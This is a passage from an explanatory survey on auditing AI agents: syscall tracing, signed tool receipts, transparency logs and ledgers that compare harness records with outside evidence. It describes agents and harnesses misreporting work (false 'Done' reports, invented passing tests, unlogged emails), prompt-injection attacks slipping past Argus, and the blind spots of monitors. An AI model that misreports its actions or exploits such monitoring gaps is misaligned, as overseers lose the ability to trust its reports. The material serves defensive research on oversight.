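- A new process inherits the mark of its parent.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

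In the test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then started a program that read the file, and copied data into its own log. Langfuse, which traces applications from the inside, recorded only the agent's part. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two software versions and two computers. Every run repeated the same prepared scenario with a known answer, so the results show that the rules work reliably but not how many false links the rules would produce on a busy machine.

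The fourth rule is likely to produce some. It preserves the connection when a short-lived process does the work and exits, but it marks the parent even if the parent never uses the result. Cui and colleagues note that Linux sometimes assigns an orphaned process to a new parent, such as systemd, the program that starts most services on many Linux machines. If systemd became marked, every service it started afterwards would inherit the mark under the first rule. Marks also disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel clears file information from memory.

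### How much recording slows a run

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later timed AgentSight and AgentLoupe on similar tasks, with five runs each.

| Task | AgentSight, timed by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, timed by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, timed by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
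| Reading a code project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The average in the first column is 2.9%. With so few runs, these percentages are rough. The 4.9% is a difference of 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and an agent's running time varies a lot for other reasons. When Bühler and colleagues ran twelve tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without, the standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the monitored runs were faster, which the monitoring can't have caused. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but they calculated that confirming differences as small as those they observed would take 30 to 18,200 runs per condition.

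Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by timing a fixed series of process and file operations with no model involved. Across 90 rounds, Agent-Warden increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5%, depending on the computer and the version, so slowdown doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to recording at this level.

### Wrong links, missing events and missing meaning

A link based on timing can easily be wrong. Suppose an agent starts a test server and, five minutes later, asks to edit a file. If the server writes to its log within half a second of that request, timing and process lineage both wrongly link the write to the request. A build that runs for ten minutes keeps opening files long after the timing window has closed, so only lineage and matching arguments can link them to the request that started the build. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of AgentSight's links are correct.

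The volume of events is another difficulty. The six agents in their third case study produced 3,153 events even after merging, and a single test suite can read hundreds of files, so recorders have to leave things out. AgentSpy omits many frequent calls, including most operations on files that are already open, so its record shows that a script opened a file but not how much it read. Argus drops events when its buffer is full but counts how many it loses. A checker needs that count because a test program may have run without appearing in the record if the recorder was losing events at the time.

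The probes miss some activity. Agent-Warden doesn't record file access through memory mapping, where a program reads and writes a file as if it were ordinary memory, or through io_uring, a Linux interface for submitting operations in batches. Kashyap and colleagues note that programs written in Go or Rust often contain their own encryption code, which lacks the functions their probes attach to. For such programs, Argus records system events but not the model traffic. It also follows only one process tree, so it can't connect the work of several agents that run as separate programs.

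Even a complete list of system calls doesn't show whether an action was right, so Argus compares the calls with the user's request and passes unclear cases to a language model. With each of the four models tested, at least 73.3% of attacks failed when they involved running commands, stealing credentials or leaking information from software build logs. With three of the models, only 20% to 46.7% failed when the malicious instructions came from files, search results or web pages. Those attacks used file reads and web requests that also occur in normal work. These failures include attacks that the agent refused without help from Argus.

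The faulty refund would be just as hard to spot. Requests to refund 40 pence and 40 pounds both produce a connection to the payments service and some encrypted data. A probe on the encryption library could copy the amount before it left the machine, giving a checker a record of the request that the harness can't rewrite. But that record wouldn't show that the employee wanted 40 pounds.

The recording also covers only the local machine, so it misses what remote tools do, such as the web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Checking what a remote service did with a request requires the service's own records. Similarly, when an agent works through a web browser, system calls don't directly show what it did on a page.

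## Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

A payments service's log can show what happened to a refund only if nobody has changed it. Such changes are a minor concern when the shop reads the log directly on the service's website. They matter more when the record first passes through the company that runs the agent, or when an auditor reads it a year later. Cryptography makes changes detectable, and several recent designs use it to produce signed receipts for tool calls, but it helps much less with events that nobody logged.

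### A log with three refunds

Take a log with three entries, e₁, e₂ and e₃, for refunds of 40, 15 and 60 pounds.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. An auditor who saved the hash of e₂ can use it a year later to check whether the entry has changed, but not whether 15 pounds was the right amount.

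A digital signature is evidence of who vouched for an entry. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the signature is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The text may still be false, and the signer may have stolen the key.

In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

- h₁ = H(e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

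If someone changes the 15 pounds to 50, h₂ and h₃ no longer match the entries, and an auditor who holds h₃ will notice. If no outsider holds h₃, the writer of the log can recompute both hashes and sign the new version. The writer can also cut off e₃, because e₁ and e₂ form a valid chain by themselves. And if the 15-pound refund never entered the log, the chain runs straight from e₁ to e₃ and still verifies. When Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them, its own hash chain verified on all of them.

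Checking a chain also takes a lot of data, since an auditor has to go through every entry between two saved hashes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is present might take 800 MB with a chain but takes 3 KB with their tree.

Transparency logs are public logs built on such trees. The best-known ones list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify how they work. Apart from some marker bytes, the operator of such a log would compute the following for the three refunds:

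- a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃)
- g = H(a, b)
- root = H(g, c)

The operator signs the root and can then give two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For e₁, the proof consists of b and c. The checker hashes e₁, combines that hash with b to get g, combines g with c, and compares the result with the signed root. A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. An auditor who saved g when the log had two entries needs only c to compute the new root. If it matches the signed root, the first two entries are unchanged.

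These proofs protect a log only if people ask for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest, so anyone who submits an entry has to pass the operator's signed root on to auditors immediately. If the operator knows that nobody will audit an entry, it can change that entry without being caught. An operator could also show different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their standard and treat each log as a trusted third party. Some other logs have independent witnesses who also sign every root.

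### Receipts signed by the harness

A receipt is a signed statement that a particular tool call took place, with its main details. What it is worth depends on who signs. In NabaOS, a system that Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes, the signer is the agent's runtime, which is to say the harness. After each call it stores a receipt with these fields:

- a unique identifier and the name of the tool
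- a hash of the input and a hash of the raw output
- the number of results
- facts extracted from the output, such as a sender's name or a price
- the time and duration of the call
- the signature

The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. It labels each claim in its answer with the type of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on. The evidence types come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source. A program then checks each claim according to its label.

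| Kind of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Alice sent you three emails" | The receipt exists, its signature is valid, and the count and facts match |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The facts behind the inference are in the receipt |
| Absence | "No emails matched" | The receipt shows zero results |
| Outside source | "Rates will rise, according to Reuters" | A web tool did fetch the source |
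| No evidence | An opinion from the model | None; the program flags the claim as unverifiable |

Models supplied the labels in 85% to 92% of cases, and the program treats an unlabeled answer as having no evidence. Without a label, the program can still compare a stated number with a receipt, but it can't distinguish an inference from an observation.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It found 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. A classifier trained on features of the text found 68% of the errors, and asking the model the same question twice found 45%. NabaOS's detection rate varied by type of error, from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. The benchmark has equal numbers of six error types, and NabaOS's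 detection rates for them average 87%, so the overall figure of 91% looks too high.

The test also rather suits the method, because Basu made the errors by altering correct answers, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and the receipt has a field for that number. Reports like those Yang and colleagues collected from coding agents are harder to check this way. An agent that pushes its changes to the wrong repository and reports "Done" would have a valid receipt for the push, and its report contains no count to compare with the receipt.

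*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) came closer to real use, with receipts signed by a separate proxy between the harness and the tools. The proxy distinguishes completed calls from those that returned an error, those that the tool server rejected before running them, and those during which the server crashed. It did so correctly in a test with 40 calls. A small language model then searches the agent's reply for claims that an action is complete, and the software looks for a matching receipt. On 60 replies from live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported ones but also flagged 13 of the 34 that were true. Signing the calls seems easier than matching ordinary prose to a receipt, which is where the errors occur.

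Basu's receipts expose false statements by the model. If the harness drops a call and the model reports a booking anyway, as in Gurram's runs, the program finds no receipt and flags the claim. But the harness holds the key and writes the extracted facts, so it can sign a receipt for a call that never ran, and nothing in the design would expose the false receipt.

Two details of Basu's format further weaken the receipts as evidence for outsiders. The signature is an HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. An auditor therefore needs the key to check a receipt, and could use it to forge one. In the format as printed, the signature also doesn't cover the result count or the extracted facts, which most of the checks use. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a result count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. A checker that kept the raw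 output could still catch this by counting the results again.

### Receipts signed by the service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the signing key to the service that receives the call. The protocol, Sello, is for an owner whose agent runs on another company's computers and who trusts neither the agent nor that company. The owner has a pair of encryption keys. The public key is inside the authorization token, the signed credential that the agent shows to each service, so the agent can't substitute a different key without breaking the token's signature. When the agent makes a call, the service does the following:

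1. It checks the signature on the token.
2. It performs the action, or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and the result: "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so that only the owner can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
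6. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, normally one that the token lists.
7. It gets an inclusion proof back from the log.

To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner hashes the token and asks each log for all receipts with that hash. For each receipt, the owner confirms that it names the log that returned it, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry and checks the signature. The owner decrypts and reads the receipt only after these checks.

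Suppose the payments service used Sello. If the harness reported a refund that never happened, the owner would find no receipt for it. If a retry produced two refunds and the harness reported one, the owner would find two receipts. Sello therefore exposes false statements by the agent, the harness and the company that runs them, because none of them can sign a receipt for the service.

A service can still sign a false receipt. Figuera argues that many actions involve several services, so a receipt that no other service can confirm is suspicious, but the protocol has no formal check for this. Someone who steals a service's key can also forge receipts until the registry revokes the key. To limit the damage, owners go by when the log recorded a receipt, since a thief could backdate the time inside it.

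A service can also issue an accurate receipt for a wrong action. It would sign "success" even for the refund of 40 pence. The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the owner couldn't read the amount from it unless the service put the amount in an optional field. An owner who knew the exact form of the correct request could hash it and see that the hashes differ. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, similarly notes that a signed record of tool calls may be good evidence of what ran even when the obligation remains unmet.

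Receipts require little computation. On a laptop, creating one took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt occupies 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log, so these times exclude network delays. A service can publish the receipt in the background after it has answered the agent, although a crash before publication could presumably lose the receipt.

The first version of Sello can't guarantee that the owner gets every receipt. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A log that holds 20 matching receipts can return only ten, and all ten will pass every check. This can happen by accident, because Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may not index the field by which owners search. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, publishing each receipt in several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete.

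### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao shows that even perfect integrity, meaning that nobody changed the entries after they were written, does not guarantee completeness, meaning that every event has an entry.

The proof builds on the earlier example of two months with identical logs, where in one month the agent sent an unapproved third email but didn't log it. The agent now signs its entries and chains them with hashes, and an outside party keeps a copy of the last hash. In the month with three emails, the agent signs only two entries. Both signatures are valid, and so is the chain. The outside party's copy also matches, because the log was already incomplete when the hash was computed, so the checker still can't tell the two months apart.

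Log entries can go missing without bad intent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several programs wrote to one ledger at the same time. With two writers, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. If a system signed only the surviving records, every signature in the eight-writer log would be valid even though almost a third of the entries were missing.

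Zhao's verdicts take this into account. For a claim that every action in some period met a stated policy, an auditor can reach one of three:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one of the actions violated the policy.
- **Supported:** the records show that they cover every action in the period, and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

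One authenticated exception contradicts the claim that every action complied, because no further record can make that action comply. Supporting the claim is much harder, because however many compliant actions the auditor has seen, the agent could have taken a noncompliant one that no independent record captured. The auditor needs a way to rule out unrecorded actions, such as a gateway that every email must pass through and that keeps its own log.

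When the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor needs to know that the record of approvals is complete, because an approval may have been given and its record lost. The proofs also assume that independent writers are accurate and that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them. The last assumption is optimistic, since a faulty harness can also invent entries.

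Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must be covered by a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The auditor has the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

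One of the emails went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that a user clicked in the chat interface, and the gateway confirms the delivery, but the server has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim about March. Another email also has no recorded grant, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The verdict on that email is undecidable because the server may have issued a grant whose record was lost.

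The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. If the agent sent the fourth email, it is a second violation. The agent may have used a route that bypasses its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. But the agent shares its account, so an employee may have sent the email instead, in which case the claim doesn't cover it. The verdict on this email can't be decided until another record shows who sent it.

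A small change to the gateway, recording which program connected to it, would have settled the question. A separate mail account that only the agent could use would also have helped.

Zhao made up these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent. The argument about missing entries doesn't depend on such a test, but it isn't yet known how often auditors would end up with "undecidable" in practice. With today's logs, it could easily be most of the time.

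### Why would a service sign?

Figuera says that Sello has no adoption in 2026 and that services have no reason to issue receipts, since they would do the work and the agents' owners would benefit. Partial adoption would also have limited value, because a missing receipt could mean either that the agent made no call or that it called a service that doesn't issue receipts.

The large AI platforms don't sign records of what tools did. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock platform logs calls through CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, and OpenAI checks that calls have the right structure, but neither signs the calls. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning so that its own interface can recognize it later, which gives an owner no evidence about what a tool did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that CloudTrail's protection against changes depends on trusting Amazon, so it fails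 when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

A willing service would also have to choose a format. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) is a draft for an internet standard, and it lists seven other drafts for similar records.

Figuera describes three ways services might come to sign receipts. The law could require it, since the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. As Zhao points out, though, the Act doesn't specify which records settle a claim or who must write them, so a regulator would still have to require receipts from the receiving service. Payment systems for agents could refuse to settle transactions without a receipt, which would give sellers an immediate reason to issue receipts. Owners might also pay more for services that sign, but Figuera expects this to be slow because owners would first have to learn why receipts matter.

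Website certificates are a partly encouraging precedent. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and other programs to reject certificates that weren't in a public log, which they thought would strongly motivate issuers to submit them. Agents' owners don't yet face a comparable requirement, but a payment network could create one by refusing transactions without receipts.

A harness can also obtain signed evidence of an exchange without the service's cooperation. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses "Web Proofs", in which a third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection between the harness and the service. Neither the harness nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the harness can read the content. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange, and the harness can later reveal selected parts of it to a checker while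 hiding passwords and keys. From the service's side, the connection is no different from an ordinary one. In the paper's tests on calls to language models, the overhead was typically under three times what a direct call requires.

With a Web Proof, a harness can't alter the service's answer or invent one, as long as the notary is honest. It can still withhold a proof, and Grigor and colleagues say they don't prevent this. An owner who requires a proof for every reported refund would catch an invented refund but not one that the harness didn't report.

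An ordinary log at the service may be more useful for detecting hidden actions than a signed receipt that arrives through the harness. The mail gateway in Zhao's example issues no receipts, but its log revealed the fourth email. A shop that can read its payments service's log directly already has an independent record of its refunds. Signatures become important when the record has to pass through the party being checked, or when the shop has to convince someone else that it didn't edit the copy.

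## Comparing two records of the same run in both directions

A full comparison has to check each record against the other. In Zhao's example, an auditor who starts from the agent's log confirms three emails but misses the fourth. The auditor finds it only by starting from the mail gateway's log and looking for each delivery in the agent's log. But if a harness reports a refund that was never made, the payments service has no entry for it, so an auditor who works only from the service's log misses the false report.

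*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) detects faults in a network by having every computer log the messages it sends and receives, so that other computers can check the log. In the paper's toy protocol, a server with 10 units of storage grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another at the same time. Each client gets a normal reply, so the fault shows only when the clients combine their messages. PeerReview checks a log by rerunning the same program on the recorded inputs, which works only if the program always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Language models generally don't, so a checker for agents has to compare the records themselves.

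Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison on coding agents. They ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on 14 bug-fixing tasks, limiting each run to seven minutes. They used Claude Sonnet 5 for the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for another 140, and GPT-5.5 for a further 84 on three of the harnesses.

### What a harness's own record is worth

Before building anything, the researchers audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it and at most adds a checksum that it computes itself. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework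 with a checkable record. The audit left out harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

A hash chain wouldn't detect this kind of falsification. The chains verified in 28 falsified runs. In 14 of those runs, aider had left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it had added the claim that every test passed.

Records also lose content when nobody interferes. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It handles calls with an unexpected argument the same way. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked calls the model had issued, 37 out of 412 in total. The rejected calls never ran, so the gaps didn't hide any damage. But an investigator would misjudge what the model had tried to do, and nothing in the file indicates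 that calls are missing.

To test whether a careful reader could do without a second record, Dai and colleagues gave three models the harness's record of each run, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. The models had to identify the fault in the code, say whether the record had been altered, and quote the passages supporting each answer. They also had to mark which of these passages were corroborated, meaning they rested on something other than the agent's own words. A program then traced each quotation to its writer.

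To study alterations, the researchers copied each of 115 records and, in each copy, removed an entry, added an invented one or changed an existing one. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Twenty people judged the same records, with three people judging each copy.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated |
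|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

Gemini caught the most alterations but flagged two in five clean records. Claude was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it missed half of the alterations. All three models overrated their evidence, even under a lenient standard that counted tool output the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness hadn't written.

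Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. Claude doubted all 14 records with the invented sentence about passing tests, probably because they contained no test output. DeepSeek doubted 11 of these 14, the same share as for faithful records.

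### A ledger at two points

The outside ledger records the harness's calls to the model and its actions on the environment. On the model side, a proxy logs every request from the harness and every reply. This captures tool outputs too, since the harness has to send them to the model in its next request. On the environment side, a system-call trace records every process that starts and every file that changes. For later tests, the researchers added each process's exit code.

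The ledger is a database table that accepts new rows but no edits or deletions. Each row contains a hash of the previous one, and a public timestamping service dates the latest row. A small program copies the harness's record file while the harness is writing it, so comparing the copy with the file is enough to reveal a later edit.

All of this works only if the harness cannot write the ledger's entries itself and has no route to the model except through the proxy. In the runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues enforced both conditions with separate database accounts and a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

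The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. The ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, but it took up 2.78 times as much because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept each version.

### Units, two checks and a list of exemptions

The harnesses store their records in very different formats, from a chat log to a database. To compare them with the ledger, a short rule for each format (15 to 26 lines of code) splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The comparison then works like this:

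```
L = units in the ledger
R = units in the harness's record

forward check:
    for each unit u in L:
        if the text of u appears nowhere in the record:
            report u as an omission

reverse check:
    for each unit r in R:
        if no single ledger entry contains r
           and no exemption covers r:
            report r as a fabrication or rewrite
```

Suppose the model requests a refund of 40 and the harness writes 4000 in its log. The forward check flags the model's call as missing from the log, and the reverse check flags a logged call that the model never issued. The reverse check requires a single ledger entry to contain the whole unit, so a false sentence assembled from fragments of true ones fails. It tolerates differences in spacing and in how a format encodes special characters.

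The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately records without sending it to the model. The most common case is the last tool output of a run. If the run ends before the harness sends this output back, it appears in the harness's record but not on the model side of the ledger. Another case is cline, which shortens long outputs for the model but keeps the full versions in its record.

Each exemption depends on a unit's position in the record and its relation to the ledger, which matters for security. Aider writes error messages about badly formatted edits into its record, where they look like replies from the model. The first draft of the exemption for these messages let through any block containing aider's standard error phrases. Dai and colleagues replaced it because a dishonest harness could add those phrases to any block. The final version applies only if the harness later sent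 the same block to the model through the proxy.

### How many alterations the checks caught

The checks reported 98 of 115 alterations on the first 140 runs, which the researchers used to develop most of the rules. The later tests are more informative because the checker read one record at a time, as an auditor would, without a clean copy for comparison.

| Runs | Omissions | Fabrications | Rewrites | All alterations | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
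|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with all of them |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Dai and colleagues point out that the single false alarm in the first row isn't a fair estimate, because they wrote part of the exemption list after reading these records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check flagged almost a third of the clean records. Of these 37 false alarms, 27 came from SWE-agent, and most of the 37 had the same harmless cause, the unsent last output. The researchers had already exempted this for cline but not for the other formats.

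For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers committed all rules and exemptions to a repository before the first run, and the false alarms disappeared. A check that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms, so they compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task. The check flagged all 199.

Cline and opencode were added to this test later, under the same rules. The registered scoring script counted only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions because it couldn't read the exported database properly. Their row uses a corrected script that decodes the export and finds all 8.

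The forward check also found real faults in 15 of the 84 unaltered records in the second row, all from SWE-agent's rejected calls. It missed four of the 19 runs with lost calls, possibly because the ledger doesn't treat text shorter than 20 characters as a unit and some commands are very short. Its detection rate for this naturally occurring fault, 15 in 19, is noticeably lower than its rate for planted alterations.

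### Alterations that got through

Several misses in the first row were partly due to the test. In three of the five missed fabrications, the script that made the alterations had produced text identical to a genuine ledger entry, so the reverse check found no mismatch. The other two were in parts of the record that the rules don't cover, such as the user's prompt. When Dai and colleagues remade the fabrications without these two problems, the checks flagged all 42.

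The missed rewrite in the second row is more worrying. It changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent this output to the model, so the exemption for last outputs applied. Investigators often care most about the final test result, and the model-side record can't confirm it.

One of the later misses involved opencode, which keeps an extra display copy of each file it reads. No rule covers that copy. In cline, an exemption for shortened outputs hid one false test result. Every exemption removes some false alarms but also leaves part of the records unchecked.

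The researchers also asked a model that knew the rules to get false entries past the checks. This exposed one gap, which a small repair closed.

### When the harness misleads the model too

The ledger's model side holds what the harness sent the model, which may be false. To test this, the researchers modified mini-SWE-agent so that whenever the task's test failed, the harness substituted a passing result before the output reached either the model or the record. Both accounts then contained the same false line, so comparing them did not reveal the substitution.

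Only the environment-side record, a system-call trace, contained the test program's real exit code, which is 0 if the tests pass and another number if they fail. A simple rule compared this code with the result in the harness's record. In 11 of the 14 runs, the tests failed and the harness falsified the result. The rule caught all 11 and raised no alarms in 14 normal runs.

The model repaired the code in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false test results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the harness's record that the bug was still there. When it also had the ledger, it changed its answer to "fixed" both times. Two cases prove little, but a reader who takes every line of the ledger as fact could easily make this mistake. The model-side entries show that the harness sent the model a passing result, but the exit code shows that the test failed.

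Exit codes are also narrow evidence. If a harness changed the price in an order lookup from £40 to £30, the lookup program would still end with code 0. Catching the change would require a copy of the program's output from before the harness received it, or the shop's own order records.

### How many alerts would be real

No false alarms in 84 clean records is a good result, but it doesn't mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the check wrongly flags a fraction *p* of clean records, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 84 is (1 − *p*)^84. Setting this to 5% gives

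*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 0.035

so the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many records are false to begin with. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 records and 1 in 100 has an alteration:

- Of the 100 altered records, the checks report about 97, going by the 64 of 66 in the test.
- Of the 9,900 clean records, they flag about 347 at a rate of 3.5%.

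Only 97 of the 444 alerts, about 22%, would then be real, so the auditor would investigate more than three false alarms for every altered record.

This is the pessimistic end of the range. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 91% of the alerts would be real, and the test can't distinguish that rate from 3.5%. Including cline and opencode gives 140 clean records without a false alarm, which lowers the upper limit to 2.1% and raises the worst-case share of real alerts to about 31%. An auditor would need roughly 300 clean records without a false alarm to be confident that most alerts are real. If 1 record in 10 were false, about three quarters of the alerts would be real even at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

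The calculation also treats the records as independent draws, although the 84 runs came from only 14 tasks and three harnesses. These false alarms tend to come in batches. For example, SWE-agent's unsent last output set off the check in 27 of 28 records until an exemption covered it. A software update that changes a harness's format could suddenly cause another batch, so a quick way to recognize new harmless patterns would probably help an operator more than the average false-alarm rate.

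### Identifiers, clocks, retries and duplicates

Dai and colleagues could easily find the right ledger for each record because their own sandbox did all the outside recording and marked every row with the run's identifier. Records from separate companies rarely share such an identifier.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose agent helped with identity checks on customers. The agent's tool logs were good enough for debugging, but they didn't contain the customer's case number, so an auditor who started from a case couldn't reliably find the document lookups and policy checks behind the decision. Auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls once the institution required every tool call to include the case number. Tools built without this requirement had to be updated first. The payments service in the refund example would also have to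 store such a number. The harness supplies the number and could supply the wrong one, so a checker should still compare the amount and the recipient.

Even when two records share identifiers, the same program may have written both. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves behind. Its conversation transcript and runtime log both contain an identifier for each tool call. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. But because OpenClaw writes both files, comparing them can expose a later edit to one of them but not an entry that was false in both from the start. OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, usually the next time it starts, so an investigator who arrives a few days later may have no log to compare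 with the transcript.

Some entries in that runtime log have no link to a particular conversation, so Gruber and Hilgert could match them only by time. Matching by time is risky when an agent makes several calls within a second or when two computers' clocks disagree. It is safer to match by identifiers and the order of entries within each record, and to use timestamps only to narrow the search.

An entry that seems to be missing may also just be late. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore separate suspicion from proof. A computer that hasn't acknowledged a message is "suspected" until the acknowledgment arrives. A computer is "exposed" only when another computer holds evidence that it broke the protocol. A refund checker could similarly treat a missing service entry as suspect until a deadline passes, but report a refund of the wrong amount immediately.

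Retries need an identifier for each attempt as well as one for the task. In the doubled-refund case, matching by amount and customer could pair the one success in the harness log with either of the two refunds in the service log. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a design that gives each attempt its own identifier, so the log entry of an earlier, legitimate call can't count as evidence for a later attempt.

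The basic reverse check can miss duplicates because it lets one ledger entry match more than one entry in the harness log. If the log held two identical refunds and the ledger only one, both would match. A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only once, so it would report the second refund. But harnesses sometimes store the same output twice for harmless reasons, and this version flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the basic check had passed.

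If an identifier has several matches, a checker shouldn't just take the first. In OpenClaw, several executions can share one run identifier. A search for it then returns "ambiguous" with a list of up to 50 candidates, and the user has to choose one.

Word-for-word matching also works only if both records keep the full text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* allow recording software to filter or shorten messages, partly because messages may contain personal data. The reverse check would flag a shortened message as a rewrite. Six of the 28 later cline records caused a similar problem for the forward check, because cline had stored long file contents in a shorter form than the model received.

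### From coding tasks to refunds

The results come from short programming tasks under a single operator. Longer runs would probably produce more harmless differences. For example, when a conversation gets too long, aider has the model summarize it and keeps the summary in memory without writing it to the record. Two of aider's records lacked such a summary even in these short runs.

Keeping the network closed would also be hard. A coding agent can work without the internet if its files and tests are on the same machine, but a refund agent has to reach the payments service. The ledger would contain the model's refund call and the response the harness passed back. If the harness changed that response before the model received it, the two records would still agree, and the change could be found only by checking the service's log.

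An operator who can rewrite the ledger could make it fit any record. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, which stream their requests, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls, though these matched too. The missing copies may not matter to a company that only wants to find bugs in its own harness, but one that has to convince a customer or a court probably needs them.

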